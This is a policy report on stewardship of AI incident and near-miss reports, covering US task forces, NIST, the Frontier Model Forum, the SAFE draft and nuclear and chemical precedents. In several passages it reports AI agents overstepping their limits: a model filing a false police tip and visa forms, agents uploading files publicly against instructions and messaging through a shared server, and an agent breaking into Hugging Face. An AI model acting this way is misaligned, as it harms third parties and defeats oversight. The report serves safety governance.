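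Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to Philadelphia's police. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and that it left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic said it had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It published its own report late on Friday and said it had restricted some kinds of internet access for models during the testing phase of training.

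The White House responded that Friday through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier. Its leaders acknowledged that the activity had stopped but demanded immediate and full transparency towards the public and those affected, redress for anyone harmed, and cooperation with federal and state law enforcement. They wrote that notification was "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Axios noted that the statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement.

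Seven days later, three agencies of the same government described reporting as voluntary. The Force's statement did not create a legal duty, but a company deciding what to disclose would have to consider both messages, and would probably give more weight to the angrier one.

The Force's statement also uses the word "fraudulent", though fraud normally involves an intent to deceive and, by Anthropic's account, the model turned to the real visa form only when its practice copy failed to load. Four days after the statement, the Justice Department set up its own task force on AI. The memorandum behind it lists among its targets corporate actors "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct", as quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Nothing public connects the memorandum to Anthropic, but a lawyer who had read both it and the Force's statement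 would advise a client to describe its next incident in as few words as possible.

The officials had some reason to be angry. The false tip reached a police force in an open homicide case, and the affected agencies were entitled to hear about it quickly. But most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said the tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts the discovery at about 28 September. Anthropic then took less than two weeks to tell the police and the White House. Better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days, but a stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure.

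If officials count delay from the day of the event, they also penalise companies for searching their old records. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose in October and escaped the rebuke.

The case is a limited guide to how the government would treat near misses. Government agencies were among those affected, so Anthropic had to tell them under any reasonable rule, and the White House was speaking partly for the victims. No penalty had followed by early December, as far as public reports show. A confidential report about a failed escape from a test environment might get a quieter response, but companies have no example of that yet, so they have only this case to go on.

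### One task force, two committees

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock. The 120 days therefore end in mid-February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force with three other officials.

The Force's division of work resembles, at first glance, the separation between NASA and the FAA. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, leads a committee on reporting and response, which will design a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, leads another on law enforcement and responsibility. Scott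 Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, leads a third on critical infrastructure. According to CNA, Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

So the committee that designs the reporting system will not bring the cases. But the committees belong to the same task force, and all four leaders put their names to the October warning. They also all report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. NASA's administrator has never reported to the head of the FAA. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* relays a White House account that describes both the notification system and the law enforcement committee but mentions no barrier between them.

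Prosecutors also have a formal link to the Force. The Justice Department's task force will be the department's main contact with the White House group. Its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI, and its tasks include organising criminal and civil cases that involve AI. Bracewell's lawyers note that it will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. That guidance might help a steward if the department used it to promise developers the credit it gives companies in other fields for disclosing their own misconduct. But a prosecutor gives that credit after reading the report, so it reduces the penalty without keeping the report from the enforcer.

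Kupor described the wider aim in an interview on 12 October. He suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. According to MeriTalk, he said officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. The government may well be right to distrust companies' claims, but that approach is hard to combine with a system that depends on companies volunteering information to officials.

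Michael's position at the Pentagon makes it harder for rival developers to trust the reporting system he is designing. In February 2026 the Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Late the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced a deal to put its technology on the department's classified network, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*. Both companies would report to the new system. Michael may design it fairly, but Anthropic would have reason to ask who at the Pentagon could read its files.

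The Force met again on 12 November. Michael reported progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. According to an administration spokesperson cited in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. In that account, infrastructure companies might get legal protection, while AI developers would get standards. The officials evidently understood that fear of the law keeps companies quiet, and a later draft could give developers the same protection.

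No further meeting was publicly known as of 3 December. On that date, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still described the incident-reporting rules as something the Force had to recommend.

### How quickly politics can reach an institute

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became CAISSI after another order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February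 2025. A former head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director later that year.

The changes to the two institutes matter because ministers and presidents made them without asking a legislature. A steward promises that a report filed today will still be safe in five years, but neither institute's current leaders can bind their successors. The new names themselves do not endanger files, and much of the technical work continued under them.

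Events in June 2026 showed more directly what can happen when officials learn of a weakness in a model. Amazon told the administration about a security problem in Anthropic's newest models. At 1 pm on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw them, according to a single source quoted by Axios and relayed in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). By 5.30 pm the Commerce Department had sent a letter imposing export controls. The source said that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before release and had approval to deploy one of the models.

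The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the company could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. Anthropic called the weakness a narrow way around its safeguards and said it was no worse than the weaknesses in models already on sale.

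Two unnamed White House officials gave the government's side in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*. They said officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to the Mythos model, then learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld the name of a partner. Even on the officials' account, information that Anthropic handed over helped build the case for sanctions against it.

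A developer could conclude from this that if it reports a similar weakness in its own product to a part of the Commerce Department, it may have to withdraw the product the same day. This risk is smaller for a near miss in an internal test, because there is no product on the market to withdraw, but it would apply again as soon as the company wanted to release a model from the same family.

The US government can also restrict what American developers share with the British institute. For part of 2026 it stopped them from giving UK AISI early access to their models, lifting the block only in October. A useful report about an unreleased model would contain some of the same sensitive details, so an administration that objected to the access could object to the reports. UK AISI is better protected from American prosecutors than any US agency, but the US government could cut it off from its most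 important reporters without Britain's agreement.

### The case for NIST and the reply to it

NIST is the most obvious home for an American incident archive. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill to create a voluntary database of AI incidents, including near misses, through NIST and CISA, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

Supporters can point out that NIST doesn't license or fine anyone. It already runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, so it knows how to number, grade and describe technical failures from many sources. Developers also know its staff, since CAISI has tested several companies' models and members of a NIST consortium commented on the October practices before publication. Few other public bodies have people who could follow a transcript of an agent's escape. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found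 that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up.

NIST also investigates why buildings collapse, under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002. Its reports on these investigations cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and it can withhold some safety information that people volunteer if disclosing it would discourage others from coming forward. Congress could write a similar law for AI.

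Opponents would answer that NASA was separate from the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA, while NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which signed the June letter. A Commerce secretary who wanted to see a report would be asking a subordinate for it. The events of June only partly support this objection. Amazon's warning went to the White House, and nothing suggests that NIST passed anything on. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, had largely stayed out of the argument about Mythos. According to one official, the pressure for export controls came from the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA.

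The NSA, which runs one of the two offices that now invite near-miss reports, reportedly urged sanctions against a developer four months earlier. That makes it a worse choice than NIST. Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, also oversees the NSA's intelligence work as Director of National Intelligence. If NIST shares everything with the NSA, companies will trust NIST no more than they trust the NSA.

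CAISSI is also weak on the funding test. Congress allowed it $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of the British institute's yearly budget, and a new administration can cut or redirect such a sum without much notice. Like ASRS, CAISSI gets nearly all its money from one payer, but it lacks ASRS's long-standing users, who would protest a cut.

Rival companies might also worry about conflicts of interest, because few people understand the subject. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the institute from 2024 to 2026 and had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices, and he still advises the institute, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). There is no sign that he would see incident reports, and his public warnings have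 been critical of the industry, but a competitor would still want a written rule barring him from seeing them. Any steward would have to write such rules, because the experts it needs will often have worked for the companies that report.

The public has a different reason for doubt, which is that the administration might want the reports summarized to suit its own aims. It has resisted new regulation and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, so it might prefer a mild summary of their failures, or a harsh one about a company it dislikes. CAISSI could reassure the public by publishing its totals on a fixed date without clearance from the Commerce Department or the White House, but a secretary could withdraw that freedom unless Congress had written it into law. The same law would have to stop Commerce's export officials, the NSA and the Force from asking for the files. Exemptions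 from freedom-of-information law would not be enough, because they keep documents from the press but don't stop one official from handing them to another.

Without such a law, NIST could still receive reports after an outside body removed the names. It would get most of the technical detail it needs for its standards, and Commerce could not order it to hand over names it never held. With only eight leading developers, officials might still guess who reported a particular escape, but they would then have to get the original file from an organisation that does not work for them.

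## Could the Frontier Model Forum or another industry body hold the reports?

An industry body could keep incident reports away from government officials entirely, which would appeal to developers that remember the export controls of June 2026 or the White House's statement that October. Six large American companies already exchange confidential warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and a wider group of technology companies drafted a second scheme in August 2026. Under either scheme, the reports would go to people who understand them. But both schemes depend on the companies that would file the reports, and the history of the nuclear and chemical industries suggests that an industry body needs some leverage over members that don't report incidents.

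### Six companies and a private channel

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that it is an "industry-supported non-profit" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). US tax law classes it as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations. These exist to serve their members' common interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public. The Forum has a policy against lobbying and has put more than $10 million into research and evaluations on AI security.

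When the Frontier Model Forum launched, its founders said they would set up its charter, funding and executive board. The companies that would file reports therefore pay for the Forum and govern it. Its staff is small, and specialists at the member companies do much of the technical work. Its yearly tax return must list its total income, directors and highest salaries, but need not show how much each company pays. If the six companies paid equal fees, any one of them could cut that income by a sixth by leaving.

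In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
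- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including clues about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or "model autonomy".

Only member firms may see the information that members share, and they may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For instance, a company that learned of a new jailbreak could test its own models against it but could not use the information to design a more attractive product. The Forum has also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.

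The Forum's public descriptions of those arrangements don't mention removing the name of the company that shared something. In a group of six, removing the name would do little to hide the company, since one or two details would identify it. The Forum's arrangements are also meant to give the information to the company's rivals, so the Forum doesn't stand between them as a steward would.

The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, says that members have shared material including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used some of it to write guidance on prompts that could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. It also plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. This is plausible progress, since the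 six member companies face many of the same attackers and benefit from each other's warnings. But the update doesn't include the number of reports or an example of a failure that one company avoided because of another's warning, so readers can't use it to verify the benefits.

### Do loss-of-control events fall within the agreement?

The Forum's May 2026 brief lists autonomous action and loss of control among the risks of advanced AI, but the three categories that members agreed on in 2025 fit such events poorly. Vulnerabilities and threats mostly concern people who attack a model. Capabilities of concern cover what a model can do, but a near miss also involves the people and safeguards that should have stopped the model.

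In late May 2026, OpenAI could have told other members that its agents were able to pass messages through a shared server, because that is evidence of autonomy. Its decision a month later to let the test continue after an alert would have been harder to share on those grounds. Other developers needed to hear about that decision at least as much, since their own on-call staff might have made the same one.

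A lawyer could read the phrase "intended functionality" broadly enough to cover an agent that ignores its limits. The permitted uses would not exclude such cases, because they include better detection of anomalous behaviour and better plans for responding to incidents. The members could remove the doubt by adding control incidents and near misses to the agreement as a fourth category.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. Researchers report such cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company wrote that the industry had no framework with explicit standards for these disclosures. The company meant public disclosure, so members of the Forum may have told one another more in private.

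One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with its rules happened in April. OpenAI had told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents had trouble sharing the files, so one uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. Engineers at Google or Anthropic could have used this case to check their own multi-agent tests. The Forum does not publish a list of what its members share, so outsiders cannot tell whether those engineers heard about it before September.

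### The case for keeping near misses voluntary

The Forum's brief draws the same distinction between sharing information and reporting incidents as the slides from NIST's workshop that month. The Forum treats near misses as information to share, and argues that voluntary channels are "generally better suited" to finding and studying them.

The brief argues that a legal duty needs a threshold every company can apply in the same way. Near misses vary so much that a threshold low enough to catch them would probably be vague. Some companies would send everything, others very little, and the authority would struggle to find the reports that matter. The brief adds that companies will say less to one another if what they share can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume a company has already found the cause.

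Aviation's experience supports much of this, as do Wei and Heim's findings on separating learning from punishment. But this evidence supports voluntary reporting without showing that the industry should run it. NASA's reporting system is voluntary, and no airline controls it. The Forum also has a stake in whether reporting stays voluntary, because the companies that fund it would have to comply with any mandatory rule.

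Meserole went further in his testimony on 4 June, urging Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones and arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. The channels he meant were the Forum's agreement, developers' private contacts with the US government, and the sector bodies through which banks, hospitals and others exchange warnings about hackers.

The Forum's channel already exists, so using it is certainly faster than setting up a new one. But Meserole was speaking only a week or two after OpenAI staff first saw the agents' message board. The Forum's agreement had been in force for more than a year by then, but it lets the company decide what to share, and OpenAI's incident responders had not understood what their colleagues had seen.

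### The SAFE draft

Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so in July it could not use the agreement to ask the six members whether they recognised the server name it had found. It then helped draft a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia announced. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance began on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, when the SAFE draft appeared. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat worked on the draft with Hugging Face, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

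Members of SAFE would report three main kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026): an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, an AI system breaches confidential information, or an agent keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of each step the agent took, and the credentials it used.

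Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company that thought its agent was working in a simulation would still have to report what the agent did. This rule would cover Anthropic's four incidents, in which the models' instructions described an offline exercise.

SAFE would still miss some of the cases that alarmed officials in October. Anthropic's models submitted the false police tip and the visa applications through forms that anyone can use, with no break-in and no theft of confidential data. The three US agencies define a control incident more broadly, requiring neither. A steward that adopted SAFE's list would need to add harm done through channels open to the public.

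The dates below show when each of the draft's deadlines would have fallen for the Hugging Face break-in if they had run from 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

| Step in the SAFE draft | Deadline | Date for OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 20 July | Warned Hugging Face that day |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days | 24 July | Had no such body to report to |
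| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days | 19 August | Made its first announcement on 21 July |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October | Published a technical report in August |

A 72-hour limit also applies to telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under the staged timetable, a company could file the bare facts in the first week and explain the cause later, which answers the Forum's worry about hasty conclusions.

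OpenAI would have met most of this timetable without SAFE. The harmful delay came earlier, between the first signs in May and the discovery on 20 July, and no deadline starts until someone recognises an incident. The near-miss category, which is the least clearly defined part of the scheme, could have helped if staff had seen the message board as something to report.

Other companies have been slower to disclose incidents. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, examined 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 and found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. A structured form would make disclosures more complete, even if the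 deadlines had no effect.

Practitioners see the most value in reports that no deadline can compel. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. He added that existing systems for software flaws do not help much, because when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty code to patch and no flaw to catalogue.

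SAFE was still a proposal in the autumn. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presented it as a request for comments. Anyone can suggest changes to the public draft on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI companies made dozens more disclosures in September and October, through their own announcements and by writing directly to governments.

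### Who would keep SAFE's files?

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on the aviation system that NASA runs. According to the Linux Foundation, the draft recommends that no single vendor control SAFE's findings. The alliance itself would receive and analyse the reports, under an independent governing body that its members have yet to design. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

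Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, thinks the comparison leaves out the most important part. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he points out that his report went to a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial stake in the outcome, and that SAFE has no equivalent. He also asks who would decide whether a lesson is safe to publish, since a company could claim that publishing something embarrassing would endanger the public. He proposes publishing lessons by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out real risks, but it would not make the final decision.

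That rule would improve any steward. Accascina mainly proposes that international institutions help define incidents and spread lessons, which would involve countries outside the alliance. His proposal would not provide a steward for the reports, and he does not want international bodies to have access to confidential ones.

An unsigned critique by TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents for the web, focuses on legal risk. SAFE asks companies to preserve detailed records that it can learn from, but the draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so a plaintiff could use those records to help win a lawsuit. Axios likewise found no formal safe harbour in the proposal.

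Even without SAFE, a company cannot simply destroy evidence after a serious incident, so the logs would often exist. SAFE's report would add the document a lawyer would worry about most, an organised explanation of what went wrong, written for outsiders within four business days.

Nvidia's account of the aviation model makes this problem worse. Boitano also said that the software around an agent could act as its "flight recorder" and that experts could study the recording after an accident. But NASA's analysts work mainly from pilots' own accounts, and they pass on accident reports with the names attached. SAFE would collect both personal accounts and accident recordings without NASA's promises to reporters or the NTSB's powers.

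The alliance expects the habits of cybersecurity to make up for this, since security teams have exchanged warnings about hackers for decades. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But those warnings usually describe an attack on the company that sends them, whereas a company that reports a rogue agent is describing what its own product did to somebody else.

In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores raised a related difficulty. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, so the pilot gains from filing a report first. Nobody outside an AI company watches its tests that way. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record. That is true, but a common system doesn't give companies a reason to report.

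Membership is the other weakness. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are outside the alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Those four companies would have most of the near misses from unreleased models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He conceded that members would sometimes ask whether sharing was best for their own company. He also said Nvidia was trying "to get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new laws, which gives sceptics a reason to see SAFE partly as a way to avoid those laws.

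### How the nuclear industry checks its own members

The American nuclear industry created its own safety body after a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at 9% of full power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he wanted the company to send its customers clearer instructions.

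The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another plant of the company's design. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, set out this history in its 1979 report and called on the industry to study and share its experience systematically.

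The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. The members fund it, and their senior executives sit on its board. INPO collects reports of failures, analyses them and sends the lessons to all plants, which is the work a steward would do.

It also checks whether members act on the lessons. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants spends about two weeks at each site, watches people work and scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reviews confidential, but its president shows the scores to the members' chief executives at a private meeting each year. Chief executives do not want to come last in front of their peers, and a plant's score can also affect what its owner pays for insurance.

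The political scientist Joseph Rees studied how this pressure works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief among utilities that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees found that peer pressure had limits, which he illustrated with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the company that owned the plant a damning assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president left within months.

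INPO knew about the problem first, but the owner paid attention only after the NRC shut the plant. INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to shut plants, which INPO lacks. The NRC also gives the public an account of each plant's safety by inspecting plants itself and publishing the results. Its staff may read INPO's reviews but may not keep copies.

INPO can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where the 1977 near miss happened, found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. Still, American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by then than in 1980, though tighter NRC rules account for part of the improvement.

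INPO also does badly on two of the five tests, because its members pay for it and their executives can dismiss its head. It borrows staff from member companies, so an engineer from one utility may inspect another. The utilities could accept this because most of them had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so a visiting engineer from another state might learn how they ran their pumps but did not work for a competitor.

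### Responsible Care and the cost of having no sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning. In the early years each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to confirm the assessment.

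King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the emissions data that factories must report to the US government each year, covering about 3,600 sites belonging to some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size and type, so that large factories would not look bad simply because of their size. They then compared companies that had joined the programme with those that had not.

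Members tended to pollute more than similar companies when they joined, and they then cleaned up more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because a company can join to improve its reputation and leave the costly work to others. Companies with poor results gained the most from membership, and nothing forced them to improve.

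Later research complicates this conclusion. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) also found that members polluted more than comparable companies. But a companion study by the same researchers estimated that Responsible Care had cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. An industry programme may work well when members lose money from the failures it is meant to prevent.

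AI developers have a similar mix of incentives. A jailbreak or a stolen model hurts the developer itself, and the Forum's members already share information about both. When an AI agent breaks into a third party's server, the third party suffers much of the harm. Members therefore have less reason to volunteer reports of these break-ins and near misses, which a steward would want most.

Neither precedent covers the sharing of near misses between AI companies, and pollution is a rather distant comparison. But both suggest what to look for in an industry body.

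| Body | Who checks what a member reports? | What can a member lose by holding back? | Who stands behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Visiting teams from INPO and other plants | Standing with other chief executives; cheaper insurance | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The member itself | Very little | Environmental regulators, whose rules did not depend on the programme |
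| Frontier Model Forum | The member itself | Probably the goodwill of the other five | Regulators with narrow powers, mostly over grave harm |
| SAFE, as drafted | Experts who read the preserved records | Not yet settled | The same regulators, as observers |

The Forum looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. It doesn't inspect its members, and a company that shared nothing would face few consequences beyond annoying the other members. The separate self-regulator that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could change that if it gained real power over the companies.

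### What industry could do well

An industry body has some advantages. Its members employ most of the people who can read a record of an agent's escape and spot the flaw that made it possible. They can also move quickly. The alliance published SAFE eight days after it was formed, while in October the White House's task force gave itself 120 days to complete its first work. Companies have also shown some willingness to share. The Forum's members have exchanged confidential material since 2025, though no law required it.

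The Forum would still not be a good keeper of the archive. Suppose its staff noticed the same failure in three reports from one large member and wanted to warn the public. The member could object through the board, threaten to leave, or stop filing reports. A director with a fixed term could resist the first but not the other two. INPO can withstand a dispute with a member because leaving would have serious consequences for a nuclear operator, whereas an AI developer could leave the Forum and continue training models the next day.

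Outsiders also need some of the information. The Forum's six members include only four of the eight leading developers that Bommasani and colleagues listed. The other four are xAI and three Chinese companies, whose failures could be just as instructive. Hospitals, government departments and small software firms may run agents built on members' models, and they may be the first harmed when an agent fails. The Forum intends to add members, but each new member adds readers who could guess where a report came from. SAFE has hundreds of members, so it could safely circulate only the general lesson from a report.

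The Forum as it stands would tell the public very little. INPO's secrecy is tolerable because the NRC publishes its own findings about the same plants. No US agency inspects AI developers this way, so if the Forum kept its reports private, the public would have no other source to turn to. The Forum could publish yearly totals and types of failure without naming anyone, and even a simple count would have made its February update more convincing.

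The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* shows that at least one member does not expect voluntary arrangements to be enough. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that the company supported incident reporting rules set by legislation or regulation. He declined to commit to a deadline, saying governments should set them. A law on incident reporting would give an industry body some of the support that INPO gets from the NRC, though the content of the final rule would matter more than OpenAI's offer to support one.

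Until then, the Forum would be more useful for receiving lessons from the reports than for holding the reports themselves. An outside steward could keep the original files and send the Forum a technical version without names, under a rule that members may not pass it on. Engineers at the other companies could then check within a day or two whether their own systems had the same flaw and tell the steward what they found. SAFE, if its members adopt it, could carry a less detailed warning to companies such as Hugging Face.

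## Would firms and government both trust a federally funded research center?

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a research body that the US government funds over many years but a university, non-profit or company runs. One of them already does work similar to a steward's. Since 2007, the non-profit MITRE has held confidential safety data from competing airlines, with funding from the FAA, which regulates them. Wei and Heim argue that an incident database needs support from both industry and government before anyone learns much from it, and that the independent AI databases lack that support. MITRE's airline programme has had support from both for nearly twenty years. An AI developer would worry more about the agency sponsoring the centre than about the centre itself.

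### What the sponsor pays for

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the US government's purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), allows an agency to sponsor a centre to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. The centre may see sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and stay free of organisational conflicts of interest. It also must not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, so a centre that had read OpenAI's reports could not use them to build a rival product.

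Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the agreement between the agency and the centre lasts at most five years, and the agency may renew it after a review for up to five more. The government encourages long relationships because they help a centre attract and keep good staff. *FAR Part 35* (2025) moved the rules to a new subpart, which still limits the creation of new centres, so an AI archive would probably go to an existing one.

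The centre's duty to give its sponsor "full disclosure of its affairs" would alarm a developer. The rules do not define "affairs", so the sponsor could be entitled to see only the centre's accounts, plans and staffing, or every file it holds. A government lawyer could make a decent case for the broader reading, because the centre gets its special access to data in order to serve the sponsor. The sponsoring agreement would have to expressly exclude incident reports from this disclosure.

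### Three possible hosts

| Host | Who sponsors its centres | AI work | What a developer might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | The Pentagon, the FAA, Homeland Security, NIST and others | ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems; testing AI for agencies | Which of its other customers could see a report? |
| RAND | Mostly the Pentagon and the armed services; also Homeland Security | Research on protecting models from theft and on AI in national security | Does it advise on rules that would bind us? |
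| Software Engineering Institute (SEI), Carnegie Mellon University | The Pentagon's research and engineering office | Finding and coordinating repairs of security flaws in AI systems | Could the Pentagon ask for the file? |

All three employ people who could understand a report about an escaped agent, and none of them sells a frontier model, but they still have ties that a rival would notice. Jason Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, while he was chief executive of RAND. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. OpenAI would probably want a rule covering such cases before it sent RAND any reports.

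MITRE is the strongest candidate of the three because it has already persuaded competitors to trust it with their data.

### How MITRE holds rival airlines' data

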